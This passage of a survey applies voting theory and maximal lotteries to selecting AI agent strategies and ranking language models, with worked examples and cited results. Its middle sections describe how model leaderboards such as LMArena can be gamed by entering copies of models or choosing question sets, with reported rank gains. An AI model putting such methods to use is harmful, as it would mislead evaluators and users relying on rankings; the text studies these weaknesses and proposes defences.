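Brandl and colleagues note that the probabilities can also be shares of a budget or of time, so the platform can use the lottery as a selection rule without drawing lots. With 1,000 tasks to hand out, it would give 300 to Fast, 200 to Careful and 500 to Cheap.

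Adding the two copies of Careful doesn't change the shares of Fast and Cheap. Careful and its copies still have 20% between them, and the split depends only on how voters rank these three against each other. Every voter here prefers the original, so it keeps the full 20%.

Brandl and Brandt prove that, under mild technical conditions, maximal lotteries are the only rule that is population consistent and treats clones in this way. They also prove that no deterministic rule combines population consistency with even the weaker requirement that clones do not change other options' chances. The table takes its comparison of rules from *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) and adds the results for the example. For approval voting, everyone approves their top two.

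| Rule | Picks any Condorcet winner | Clone consistent | Population consistent | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | no | no | yes | Fast |
| Borda | no | no | yes | Fast |
| Approval | no | no | yes | Fast |
| Copeland | yes | no | no | three-way tie |
| Kemeny | yes | no | no | Fast |
| Ranked pairs | yes | yes | no | Fast |
| Schulze | yes | yes | no | Fast |
| Maximal lottery | yes | yes | yes | 30% Fast, 20% Careful, 50% Cheap |

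A maximal lottery can react oddly to small changes in the votes, despite its good result in the last row. In a three-way cycle, each option's share is proportional to the margin between the other two. If nine operators move Cheap below Fast, Cheap's lead over Fast shrinks from 20 to 2. Careful's share depends on that lead, so it collapses, and Cheap's share of the work rises from 50% to 61%. If two more operators make the same change, Fast beats both rivals and gets all the work, so Cheap's share drops from 61% to zero.

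Maximal lotteries don't protect minorities either. A Condorcet winner gets 100% of the work, however narrow its victories. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from LMArena (now Arena), a website where people vote between answers from two unnamed language models. The maximal lottery gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a probability of 100%, although users writing in some languages were noticeably less happy with it. Among the model pairs with the most disagreement, the preferred model changed between language groups 42% to 47% of the time.

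Their remedy is a *robust lottery*, which maximises the worst result over a range of possible mixes of user groups. On the LMArena data, it spread the probability over four models and raised the win rate for the worst-served group, while lowering it modestly for the best-served ones. The most cautious form considers every possible mix. In the example, each strategy would then get a third of the work, because each is some group's first choice. The sizes of the groups would no longer matter, so the result would depend heavily on who defines the groups and how much each should count. Robust lotteries also no longer satisfy population consistency, though they still resist clones.

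### Test tasks as voters

Lanctot and colleagues introduced voting as a way to evaluate general AI agents, in which each task or game acts as a voter. Vote'N'Rank, a similar method for language benchmarks, appeared around the same time.

Voting helps because scores on different tasks are in different units. In a comparison of agents on 54 Atari video games, for example, every agent scored below −10,000 in the skiing game. Nash averaging, an older method, chooses task weights by treating evaluation as a contest between agents and tasks. On the raw scores, it would have put all its weight on skiing. After Lanctot and colleagues rescaled the scores, it still used only four of the 54 games. Voting uses only the order of the agents within each game, so the scores don't need to be rescaled.

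But ballots also omit how much better one agent is than another. An agent that is slightly better than its rival on nine tasks but deletes the customer's files on the tenth still wins by nine ballots to one. To account for harms like that, a platform would need to set a separate minimum standard or give the tenth task far more weight.

To get a full ranking, Lanctot and colleagues compute a maximal lottery, remove every agent that received a positive probability, and repeat with the rest. They tried this on 25 language models tested on the eight kinds of task in AgentBench, a benchmark for agents. GPT-4 was the Condorcet winner. The next five rounds also had one winner each, and the seventh split the probability between two models, at 56% and 43%. The method shows which agents clearly outrank the rest and which are hard to separate. Because its output is a ranking, Arrow's theorem applies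 again, and the method fails the independence condition.

Lanctot and colleagues also used voting to predict results in Diplomacy, a seven-player negotiation game. They used each method to rank the players from about 28,000 games between people, then compared the rankings with the results of 3,000 other games. Copeland's method made the fewest errors. Approval voting also did better than Elo, the standard rating system, while Borda did worse. They didn't test maximal lotteries, which would have needed a matrix of about 2.8 billion entries for the 52,958 players.

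The rules often rank the same agent first. All nine voting methods put Rainbow first on the Atari games. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) reports a contest between language-model agents in social situations where interests partly conflict. Elo and the voting methods produced the same top three, in the same order, among the six finalists, although one experimental method had put a different agent first over the full field. The choice of rule may hardly matter when the data haven't been manipulated and one agent is clearly ahead, but it matters more when the race is close or somebody tampers with the list of entrants.

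### What clones do to Elo and to leaderboards

Elo gives each player a single number, r, and predicts the probability that player i beats player j as

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i) ÷ 400))

A single number per player can't represent a cycle. If rock, paper and scissors each beat one of the others, Elo gives all three the same rating. Elo can also miss a Condorcet winner. Lanctot and colleagues describe an imaginary pentathlon in which agent C beats both rivals in most events, yet Elo gives C the same rating as A.

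Clones distort Elo even when there is no cycle. In another of their examples, A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. With ten copies of B in the pool, Elo predicts that A will beat C only 63% of the time.

This happens because two close matchups and one lopsided one don't fit on a single scale, so the ratings are a compromise. If every pair plays equally often, the best fit with one B already puts A's chance of beating C at about 78%. Each copy of B adds more close matches, so the matches between A and C have less influence on the fit. With unlimited copies, the prediction would fall to about 57%, which is what the two close matchups alone imply.

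Most leaderboards for language models use the Bradley–Terry model, which is closely related to Elo and also gives each model one strength score. Earlier work had shown that this amounts to a Borda count, so Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, tested whether adding copies of a model can change the rankings, as it can under Borda. They used more than 100,000 LMArena votes on 55 models and added ten copies of whichever existing model would help a chosen target most. The copied model was usually another developer's, and one that the target beat more convincingly than its rivals did. The largest gain was from 19th place to 4th, but gains of one to seven places were more typical.

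Choosing the questions could also change a model's rank. When tasks are treated as voters, this amounts to choosing the voters. Adding comparisons in Hungarian raised one model from 33rd to 18th. Combining extra copies with selected questions moved one model up 45 places.

The experiments used a stored dataset and assumed that a copy would get exactly the same votes as its original. Arena's main text leaderboard has over five million votes and would be harder to move, but the number of manipulated votes needed grows only in proportion to the total.

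Fleisig and colleagues propose weighting the votes so that low ranks count for less. They model this on a variant of the Borda count in which a first place is worth 1 point, a second place 1/2, a third 1/3 and so on. The Pacific island state of Nauru uses this variant for elections, and strategic nominations seem much less effective there than in Kiribati, which has used the ordinary Borda count. On the LMArena data, a weighting of this kind cut the largest jump from 15 places to 8, but the average possible gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81.

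In the small example, the Nauru rule gives Fast 65.8 points, Cheap 60.8 and Careful 56.7. However many copies are ranked just below Careful, it cannot pass Fast, whose score never falls below 57.5. But a single copy lowers Cheap's score to 53.3, which moves Careful from third place to second.

Clones can also win through luck, even if all voters have the same tastes. Each entry in an arena gets its own random sample of votes, so an owner with several copies has several chances of a lucky score. With ten equally good models from ten owners, each has a 10% chance of coming first. An owner who enters ten copies raises that chance to 10/19, or 53%. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated votes using Arena's published scores and found that one extra copy moved some models up seven places or more. The effect was larger in arenas with fewer votes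 per pair of models.

Hays and colleagues' solution is to have each owner rank their own models in advance. No model can then score higher than any model its owner ranked above it. If an owner enters two identical copies and ranks the first higher, a lucky score for the second doesn't help, because the first copy's score caps it. They prove that an owner gains almost nothing from copies once there are enough votes. The rule works without detecting which models are copies, but it requires knowing which models belong to the same owner, so one party posing as several could get around it.

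Maximal lotteries don't fully solve this problem either, because their guarantee covers only copies whose margins are no better than the original's. A copy with a lucky sample of votes has better margins.

### Ratings for more than two players

A maximal lottery treats evaluation as a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, but many interactions between agents don't fit that model. In *Deviation Ratings*, Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) offer a clone-proof rating for any number of players and any payoffs. For example, they suggest treating a model leaderboard as a three-player game in which two players choose models and the third chooses the prompt.

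The method looks for a plan that randomly assigns strategies to all the players and is a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, meaning that no player would gain on average by committing to one fixed strategy before seeing their assignment. A strategy's rating is the change in payoff a player would get by switching to it while everyone else follows the plan.

There are usually many stable plans. Marris and colleagues first make the largest of these changes as small as possible, then fix the strategies that determine it and repeat the calculation for the rest. The resulting ratings are unique and never above zero, and a rating closer to zero is better. Adding a copy of a strategy doesn't change any existing rating.

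In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, the only stable plan is for both agents to defect. Switching to cooperation would reduce an agent's payoff from 1 to 0, so cooperation gets a rating of −1 and defection gets 0. These ratings correctly describe which strategy earns an agent more, but a platform that used them to choose strategies would select for free riders, just as it would if it used payoffs. A vote by the people affected could rank cooperation above defection.

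A clone-proof rating also doesn't make the selection rule clone-proof. A copy gets the same rating as its original, so a platform that hands out work in proportion to ratings gives each copy its own share. In the earlier example with scores of 60, 30 and 10, the middle strategy got 30% of the work. If its owner enters two copies that also score 30, the three entries together get 90 out of 160, or 56%. A maximal lottery avoids this because the copies and the original split the original's share.

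Researchers have recently focused mostly on making voting methods more practical. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) mentions two methods, Soft Condorcet Optimization and KemenyEl, that compute rankings as results come in. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) extends maximal lotteries so that different agents can win in different contexts. That could suit a platform where Careful is best for payments and Fast is best for web searches. The difficulty is missing data, because a voter compares only a few of the agents in any one context.

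### Lark

Tanugula, Chintapalli and Chandra (2025), in *Lark*, put a vote inside an evolutionary process. Lark's strategies are written plans for problems such as where to build infrastructure or how to run a campaign, so it selects among proposals by an AI system, not among agents already at work. Its procedure still resembles the governing loop closely:

1. A language model writes several plans and revises some of them to fix weaknesses.
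2. Simulated stakeholders rank all the plans.
3. A Borda count combines the rankings, with each stakeholder's points multiplied by an influence weight. Plans that are too long lose part of their score.
4. The system copies high-scoring plans at random, with better chances for higher scores, and rewrites each copy to suit a particular group or objective.
5. The best plans form the next generation, and the process repeats.

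Tanugula and colleagues compared Lark, after five generations, with other systems on 30 invented scenarios. An AI judge scored each plan out of 50 for qualities such as completeness and feasibility. Lark averaged 29.4, against 23.7 for DeepSeek-V3.1, the model it runs on. OpenAI's o3 averaged 28.8 at about the same cost as Lark, and the difference in their scores was not statistically significant.

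Replacing the Borda count with simple averaging lowered Lark's score by 2.4 points, and removing the copying and rewriting lowered it by 3.5. The vote therefore seems to help, but the evidence that it serves stakeholders is weak. The stakeholders were simulated, and the judge scored the quality of the plans, not whether real people on each side would accept them.

Tanugula and colleagues describe their vote as robust to strategic manipulation, but they didn't test this, and the Borda count is a poor basis for the claim. Lark's copying step could distort the vote even if nobody tries to cheat. Suppose the three groups' sizes are the influence weights, Lark copies Fast, the leader, and everyone ranks the copy just below the original. Fast's lead over Cheap then grows from 20 points to 60, although 60 of the 100 voters prefer Cheap to Fast. The larger lead makes Fast more likely to be copied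 again.

The rewriting may weaken this effect, because voters might not all rank a copy that suits third parties better next to Fast. Lark could also count the same rankings with a clone-consistent rule such as ranked pairs, and then the copies wouldn't add to Fast's lead.

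## Continuous voting by pairwise comparison

To calculate a maximal lottery, a platform must collect its voters' preferences and compute all the majority margins, then repeat this whenever voters change their minds or new strategies arrive. *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (Brandl and Brandt, 2021) describes a process that approximates the same result one comparison at a time and can run indefinitely.

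### The urn process

Brandl and Brandt imagine an urn full of balls, each with the name of one option on it. In a population of agents, each ball is an agent and its label is the agent's strategy. A round has three steps:

1. The platform draws two agents at random.
2. A random stakeholder says which of the two agents' strategies they prefer.
3. The losing agent switches to the winner's strategy. If both agents already had the same strategy, nothing changes.

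Occasionally, the platform skips the comparison and gives a random agent a random strategy from the full list. The probability of this in any round is the *mutation rate*, r.

Here is how four rounds might go with ten agents:

| Round | Agents drawn | Stakeholder | Winner | Fast | Careful | Cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | Fast and Careful | Operator | Fast | 5 | 2 | 3 |
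| 2 | Fast and Cheap | Third party | Cheap | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | Careful and Cheap | User | Careful | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | Fast and Careful | Third party | Careful | 3 | 4 | 3 |

After three rounds the population is back where it started. Careful then wins round 4, although 75 of the 100 voters prefer Fast. A single voter decides each round, so the 25 third parties make Careful win a quarter of its comparisons with Fast.

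### Why the shares circle

Over many rounds, random variation averages out, and a strategy's share grows if its average majority margin against the current population is positive. Fast beats Careful by 50 votes and loses to Cheap by 20, so it grows while Cheap's share is less than 2.5 times Careful's. Cheap grows while Fast's share is more than 1.5 times Careful's, and Careful grows while Cheap's share is more than 1.67 times Fast's. All three shares stay constant only at the maximal lottery, which is 30% Fast, 20% Careful and 50% Cheap.

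The population doesn't go straight there. From equal shares, Fast grows first, at Careful's expense. Cheap then has plenty of Fast agents to beat and few Careful agents to lose to, so it grows until Careful recovers, and then Fast follows. In a very large population with no mutation, the shares would go round the same loop for ever:

| Point on the loop | Fast | Careful | Cheap |
|---|---|---|---|
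| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Fast at its highest | 48% | 15% | 37% |
| Careful at its lowest | 34% | 8% | 57% |
| Cheap at its highest | 19% | 13% | 68% |
| Fast at its lowest | 15% | 24% | 61% |
| Careful at its highest | 24% | 37% | 39% |

The average over the whole loop is 30/20/50. Small loops take about 18 rounds per agent, or 18,000 rounds for 1,000 agents.

Mutation pulls the shares gently towards equality, which turns the loop into an inward spiral. With a mutation rate of 2%, each small loop is about a third smaller than the last. The spiral ends at roughly 31/20/49, slightly off the maximal lottery.

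### Margins in place of earnings

For d strategies, the expected change in a strategy's share, per round per agent, is

2 × (1 − r) × share × average margin + r × (1/d − share)

where the margin is a fraction of the voters, so 50 votes out of 100 count as 0.5. The first term is replicator dynamics with majority margins in place of earnings. The second is mutation, which helps strategies whose share is below 1/d and shrinks the others.

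Under selection by payoff, a strategy spreads only if it earns more than the population average, which can rise or fall. Under pairwise voting, the average margin across the population is always zero, because every vote for one strategy is a vote against another.

Having a vote may still not help the third parties, because they have only 25 votes however much Fast's mistakes harm them. In a contest between Fast and Careful alone, Fast would take over under either system, since it earns more and most voters prefer it.

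### The theorem and its proof

Under Brandl and Brandt's theorem, the platform can choose how close the shares should be to a maximal lottery, and in what fraction of rounds. If the mutation rate is low enough, and the population is large enough for that rate, the shares will be that close in at least that fraction of rounds in the long run. This holds with probability 1, whatever the starting shares, and the probability of falling short shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. The distribution of winners also comes close to a maximal lottery.

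The proof starts with an infinite population, where chance has no effect and the equation above gives the exact path. Brandl and Brandt track the population's distance from the path's end point using relative entropy, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. They show that mutation makes this distance shrink continuously. Without mutation, the distance can stay constant, which is why the shares loop.

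A large finite population follows the same path closely for a while, but eventually drifts away. The proof therefore divides time into long periods and restarts the ideal path from the population's actual position at the start of each. The path gets close to its end point early in each period, so the population spends most of its time near that point. As the mutation rate falls, the end point approaches the maximal lottery.

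### Why the mutation rate cannot be zero

Without mutation, a strategy that has died out can't come back, and chance eventually removes all but one. *Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games* (2014), a review of similar models from biology and physics, reports that the average time until only one of three strategies is left grows only in proportion to the size of the population.

The survivor may also be an odd choice. *Zero-one survival behavior of cyclically competing species* (2008) describes a "law of the weakest" in populations of more than about 100, where the strategy that displaces its victim most slowly is most likely to survive. In the example, that would be Cheap, which beats Fast by only 20 votes. The law may not apply exactly to voting, though, because in the paper's model the stronger species always wins an encounter.

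A mutation rate that is too low for the population size also distorts the result. Suppose one strategy always takes over completely before the next newcomer arrives. A single Fast agent has a 67% chance of taking over a population of Careful agents, a single Careful agent has a 46% chance against Cheap, and a single Cheap agent has only a 33% chance against Fast. The population would therefore stay all Fast the longest. In the long run it would be all Fast 45% of the time, all Cheap 32.5% and all Careful 22.5%, so even the average would be wrong.

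The mutation rate also has to be low compared with the majority margins. In the earlier example where a few operators turned against Cheap, the last two cut its share under the maximal lottery from 61% to zero. With 2% mutation, the urn process would cut it from about 46% to 11%. A platform might prefer the smaller drop, but these shares are far from those of the maximal lottery.

### How many balls and rounds

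Brandl and Brandt simulated three sets of preferences, each with 900 voters.

| Preferences | Balls | Rounds | Mutation rate | Maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three options with a Condorcet winner | 50 | 1,000 | 2% | All on the winner |
| Three options in an even cycle | 5,000 | 500,000 | 4% | One third each |
| Three options in an uneven cycle, plus one that loses to all of them | 50,000 | 10 million | 1% | 1/3, 1/6, 1/2 and 0 |

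From round 177 on, the Condorcet winner had at least 90% of the balls in all but three rounds. Only 160 of the 900 voters had been consulted by then. Brandl and Brandt calculate that, for these preferences, 70 balls are enough to keep the winner's share above 90% in at least 90% of rounds.

Cycles require a much larger population to keep the shares steady. In the even cycle, the urn started with a single type of ball, moved towards equal shares and then stayed near them most of the time. In the Fast, Careful and Cheap example, each share typically deviates by 8 to 10 percentage points, based on a rough calculation with 1,000 agents and 2% mutation. Reducing that to one point would take about 100,000 agents.

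A platform could run this process on a list of 100,000 labels instead of real agents, then divide its work in the same proportions as the labels, or in their average proportions over a long period. But every comparison still needs a stakeholder's judgement, and ten million rounds is about twice the number of votes on Arena's main text leaderboard.

### Voters and strategies that come and go

Voters compare two strategies when asked and never have to rank them all. Most may never be asked. The number of rounds needed doesn't depend on the number of voters, so the first simulation could have gone the same way with nine million voters. Voters can also keep their choices private. In the physical version, a voter can draw two balls in secret and put back two with the winning label, without showing which label lost.

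Nobody has to collect the votes centrally, though on a digital platform somebody has to make the random draws fairly and decide who counts as a stakeholder. Nobody has to detect changes in preferences either. The process can start from any mix of strategies, so when preferences change, it begins moving towards the new maximal lottery.

The process copes well with some kinds of mistakes. If voters made mistakes independently and each was right only 61% of the time, like the agents in Anthropic's book-swapping experiment, all the majority margins would shrink to 22% of their true size. The maximal lottery would still be 30/20/50, because it depends only on the ratios between the margins. The process would be slower, taking around 80 rounds per agent for a small loop, and would need a lower mutation rate.

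Adding a strategy can increase an existing one's share of the work. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) gives an example in which a third option raises an existing option's probability under the maximal lottery from zero to one third. Here, if Fast and Cheap are the only strategies, Cheap wins by 60 votes to 40 and gets all the work, but adding Careful raises Fast's share from zero to 30%. Fast's owner would therefore have a reason to enter Careful, and protection against clones wouldn't help, because Careful isn't a clone of either strategy.

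### Voting against a favourite

A voter who cares only about the current round should answer truthfully, because the answer decides which of two strategies wins. Brandl and Brandt call this *myopic strategyproofness*, and it doesn't cover voters who consider later rounds.

Suppose ten users always choose Careful over Fast, although Fast is their favourite. Fast's margin over Careful drops from 50 to 30, and the maximal lottery changes from 30% Fast, 20% Careful and 50% Cheap to 37.5% Fast, 25% Careful and 37.5% Cheap. These users get more of their first and second choices and less of their last, because choosing Careful lowers the probability of Cheap, the only strategy that beats Fast. Stakeholders on a platform that runs for years have plenty of time to discover this tactic.

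The process also occasionally deploys bad strategies. A random voter may choose a strategy that most people dislike, and mutation can bring back one that everybody dislikes. In the simulation with 50,000 balls, mutation would keep the option that loses to all the others at about 0.4%, or nearly 200 balls. If those balls were agents with access to customers' files, they could do real damage. The theorem still holds if some mutations are more likely than others, so a platform could introduce untested strategies less often. It could also try them first on work where mistakes do little harm.

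### Should a lottery become a population?

Turning a lottery's probabilities into shares of the work lets users, operators and third parties each see their favourite strategy some of the time, whereas most of the deterministic rules in the previous section give all the work to Fast. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that drawing answers from a mix of language models that reflect different people's preferences keeps the answers varied, while training hard towards a single score tends to narrow them.

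Halpern and colleagues also report that, with only one comparison from each person, no rule can be sure of finding the option with the highest welfare, meaning people's average satisfaction. If people usually choose what they value more, the maximal lottery's worst case is close to the best any rule can achieve. Borda's worst case is at least about twice as bad.

But a Condorcet winner still gets all the work, so a platform that wants diversity for its own sake needs a different rule. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) offers one possible rule, which chooses the top k models so that, for any excluded model, the share of users who prefer it to the chosen set is at most on the order of 1/k. This makes it hard to leave out a sizeable minority with a clear favourite.

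Harm to minorities is a more serious objection. In a one-off lottery, the third parties would have a 70% chance of avoiding Fast altogether. When the lottery's probabilities become shares of a population, Fast is certain to do about 300 of every 1,000 tasks. That may be a fair compromise if its mistakes are only annoying, but 30% is far too much if it sometimes deletes other people's data, and the third parties don't have the votes to stop it.

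The platform therefore has to exclude unacceptable strategies before voting starts and remove them from the list that mutation draws on. Who should have such a veto is a separate question. Exclusion can change the outcome greatly. Without Fast, Careful beats Cheap by 65 votes to 35, and its share of the work rises from 20% to 100%.

Khalaf and colleagues show that a platform can limit cost or require a minimum benchmark performance when it calculates a lottery. These requirements would not be enough, because they apply to the average across the mix, and a dangerous strategy with a small share could still pass if the others scored well.

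### Maximal lotteries in AI since 2025

Recent experiments have used maximal lotteries both to train language models and to choose between finished ones. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) examines their use in training. The standard training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that score well on a reward learned from people's choices. The usual form of this method amounts to a Borda count.

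Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, on 2,048 simulated comparisons and then asked it to name a favourite colour. Two fifths of the simulated people ranked red first, then green, then blue, and the rest ranked blue first, then red, then green. Blue was the majority's first choice, but the standard method trained the model to answer red. When they removed green, the same method produced blue. A method based on maximal lotteries produced blue both times.

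In another test, with preferences in an even three-way cycle, the standard method always produced the same colour, while the lottery-based method produced each colour about a third of the time. These results match the theory, but a single question with three one-word answers is a very easy test.

In real votes from LMArena, Khalaf and colleagues found that the maximal lottery's win rate differed by about 6 percentage points between the votes used to calculate it and new votes. Their most cautious robust lottery cut the gap to about 2 points. Halpern and colleagues add that near-copies of an option can shift a maximal lottery, no matter how little they differ from the original.

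*Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* tested whether a single lottery is enough for all kinds of work. Its method, NashEval, learns a separate lottery for each context. The researchers tried it on ten language models with 8,742 prompts and on five driving agents in 256 configurations. They measured *exploitability*, the largest advantage a rival choice of agents could gain. Lower exploitability is better.

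| Method | Language models | Driving agents |
|---|---|---|
| One maximal lottery for everything | 0.423 | 0.105 |
| Bradley–Terry scores for each context | 0.395 | 0.099 |
| NashEval's lottery for each context | 0.380 | 0.066 |

For the language models, most of the improvement came from taking context into account, since even Bradley–Terry scores, which can't represent cycles, did better than a single lottery. For the driving agents, most of it came from the separate lotteries. The preferences came from three artificial judges, so it isn't clear how large either effect would be with real stakeholders.

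None of these experiments ran the urn process itself, but Maura-Rivero and colleagues call it a promising way to keep a model up to date as people's values change, provided the updates avoid abrupt shifts that hostile users could exploit.

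## Whose preferences count and how much

The platform in the running example has so far counted 100 voters: 40 users, 35 operators and 25 third parties. Somebody chose those numbers, and different ones could have changed the winner. If the platform decides that third parties deserve more say and changes the weights to 30, 25 and 45, Careful now wins the Borda count, even though no group has changed its ranking.

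| Strategy | Borda score with weights 40/35/25 | Borda score with weights 30/25/45 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 115 | 85 |
| Careful | 90 | 120 |
| Cheap | 95 | 95 |

Plurality, approval voting, ranked pairs, Kemeny's method and Schulze's method also switch from Fast to Careful. Under Borda, Careful overtakes Fast once the third parties have more than a third of the total weight. Anyone who knows the rankings can therefore argue for weights that make their preferred option win.

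The maximal lottery changes more strangely, from 30% Fast, 20% Careful and 50% Cheap to 50% Fast, 40% Careful and 10% Cheap. The share of Careful, the third parties' favourite, doubles, but the share of Fast, their last choice, also rises sharply. Fast's share depends on Careful's lead over Cheap, which the extra third-party votes widen from 30 to 50.

### Who belongs in the electorate

*Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) describes political philosophers' two main answers to the question of who should have a vote. The *all-subjected principle* gives a vote to everyone who has to obey the decision, while the *all-affected principle* gives one to everyone who feels its effects.

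On an agent platform, the two principles give very different electorates. Users and operators are subject to the platform's decisions because they have accepted its terms, while third parties are only affected by them. If third parties have no vote, Fast beats Careful by 75 votes to 0 and Cheap by 40 to 35, and so gets all the work. The all-affected principle gives third parties a vote, but it doesn't set a clear limit on who counts as affected. A person who receives one unwanted message a year is also affected, and it seems odd to give that person the same vote as someone who lost a week's work.

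The platform could give each group equal weight, regardless of its size. In the example, Borda then produces a three-way tie. But if the operators persuade the platform to list hosting companies and resellers as separate groups, there are four groups, and Cheap wins with 5 points to Fast's 4 and Careful's 3. Splitting the users in the same way would make Fast win, and splitting the third parties would make Careful win.

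### Strength of preference

Suppose the platform could measure how good or bad each strategy is for each person, where 0 means the person is as well off as they would be with no agents.

| Strategy | Each of 40 users | Each of 35 operators | Each of 25 third parties | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 | 0.5 | −4 | −42.5 |
| Careful | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 | 52 |
| Cheap | 0 | 1 | 0 | 35 |

These numbers fit the original rankings. Borda chose Fast with the original weights, but Fast has the lowest total utility and Careful the highest. The third parties' ballots would look the same if Fast lowered each one's utility by 0.1 instead of 4, and in that case Fast would have the highest total.

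Adding utilities assumes that one unit means the same for everybody. If the platform doubts this, it can rescale each person's numbers so that their worst option counts as 0 and their best as 1. The sums then become 55 for Cheap, 53.1 for Fast and 45 for Careful. Counting ranks, raw utilities and rescaled utilities therefore gives three different winners for the same people with the same rankings.

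The philosopher John Rawls objected to such comparisons in principle. *Artificial Persons* (2026) illustrates the objection with one citizen who wants a nature reserve and another who wants a golf course just as strongly. A state that weighs the two desires must judge which matters more, and reasonable citizens will reject that judgment. The paper adds that it is disrespectful to make people's claims depend on an inspection of their inner lives.

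That objection is weaker for most of the harm agents do. A platform can estimate how many hours it takes to restore deleted files without asking how anyone feels. The estimate can also be rough. In the example, Careful has the highest sum whenever Fast does more than 0.22 of harm to each third party, so a platform that underestimated the true harm of 4 by a factor of ten would still choose correctly.

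Self-reported utilities are less reliable, because people who know that strong feelings count have a reason to exaggerate them. Some systems therefore infer strength of preference from what people are willing to give up, as quadratic funding does from their contributions. But money is a poor measure of strength of preference when some people are much richer than others.

### Sum, worst-off, product or ranking

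The best-known argument for adding utilities comes from the economist John Harsanyi. In 1955 he proved that if each person and a social planner choose consistently between gambles, and the planner is indifferent whenever everyone else is, the planner must maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities. The theorem does not determine the weights. Harsanyi defended equal weights separately, by imagining somebody who must choose a society without knowing which person in it they will be.

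Critics usually object that a sum lets many small gains outweigh a few large losses. With 230 users instead of 40, Fast would win with a sum of 147.5 to Careful's 147, even though every third party would still lose 4 and each user would get only 0.5 more than under Careful.

A second position gives priority to the worst off. Its strictest version ranks the strategies only by the worst outcome anyone gets under each. That outcome is −4 for Fast, 0 for Cheap and 0.2 for Careful, so Careful ranks first, however many users there are. But this rule would also reject a large benefit for thousands of people to spare one person a trivial loss. Milder versions count everybody and give extra weight to those who are badly off.

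The *Nash product*, from John Nash's 1950 work on bargaining, multiplies people's gains instead of adding them, so the gains don't need a common unit. If the platform multiplied all the operators' utilities by ten, every strategy's product would grow by the same factor and the ranking would stay the same. However, the method requires an agreed starting point from which to measure gains. If the starting point is having no agents, Fast is ruled out because it leaves the third parties worse off, Cheap scores zero because it gives users nothing, and Careful wins. If Fast is already running and the platform measures gains from there, users lose from any change, so no alternative benefits everyone and Fast stays.

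Purely ordinal rules, such as those in the earlier table of voting methods, use only rankings. They therefore avoid all these comparisons, but they cannot distinguish a mild dislike from serious harm.

The first three positions all lead to Careful when there can be only one winner, but they lead to different results when the platform can divide the work. The table assumes that people value a mix at the average of its parts.

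| Rule | How it divides the work |
|---|---|
| Sum of utilities | 100% Careful |
| Best result for the worst-off group | 7% Fast, 69% Careful, 24% Cheap |
| Nash product | 81% Careful, 19% Cheap |
| Maximal lottery, from rankings alone | 30% Fast, 20% Careful, 50% Cheap |

The worst-off rule gives Fast a small share because the users would otherwise be the worst-off group. Under its mix, everybody has the same utility, 0.41. A platform that can't settle the philosophical question could still conclude from this table that the maximal lottery gives Fast far too large a share.

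The platform can also weight votes by utility. The difference in utility between the best and the worst strategy is 5 for each third party, 1 for each user and 0.8 for each operator. If votes were weighted in proportion to these differences, third parties would have 65% of the total vote, and Careful would be the Condorcet winner. But the platform would again have to compare utilities between people, which voting was supposed to avoid.

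### Proportional selection

Most platforms keep more than one strategy. Suppose a platform has five places and ten candidate strategies. Sixty voters approve the same five strategies, and the other 40 approve the remaining five. In a simple count, the majority's strategies take every place, with 60 votes each against 40.

*Proportional approval voting* chooses the set of strategies with the most points. Each voter gives a set 1 point if it contains one strategy they approve, another 1/2 for a second, 1/3 for a third, and so on.

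| Places for the majority's strategies | Places for the minority's strategies | Points from the 60 voters | Points from the 40 voters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 137 | 0 | 137 |
| 4 | 1 | 125 | 40 | 165 |
| 3 | 2 | 110 | 60 | 170 |
| 2 | 3 | 90 | 73.3 | 163.3 |

If the majority's fourth place goes to the minority as its second, the total score loses 60 × 1/4 = 15 points and gains 40 × 1/2 = 20. If the majority's third place also went to the minority, the total would lose 60 × 1/3 = 20 points and gain only 40 × 1/3 = 13.3. The rule therefore gives the majority three places and the minority two, which matches the 60–40 split among the voters.

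*Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (2014) introduced a minimum test for rules of this kind. With 100 voters and five places, 20 voters are enough to deserve one place, so if 20 or more all approve the same strategy, at least one of them must approve a winner. The simple count fails this test badly here, since 40 voters agree on five strategies and get none of them.

*Proportional Justified Representation* (Sánchez-Fernández, Elkind and colleagues, 2016) proposes a stricter test based on how many places a group gets. Forty voters who agree on at least two strategies must get two places. The paper also examines a faster version of proportional approval voting that fills the places one at a time. This version passes the basic test with three, four or five places but can fail with six or more, so a large marketplace can't rely on it.

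Proportional voting also limits the effect of adding copies of a candidate. If the majority's five candidates are Fast and four copies of it, a simple count would give them every place on the platform, but the proportional rule still keeps two places for the minority.

However, including a strategy the minority likes doesn't protect the minority from strategies it fears. If one of the majority's three strategies deletes other people's files, the 40 minority voters still lose theirs.

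### Vetoes and minimum standards

That kind of protection requires a limit on what people may vote for. The simplest limit is a veto for each group. In the example, however, the users would veto Cheap, the operators would veto Careful and the third parties would veto Fast, leaving the platform with no options.

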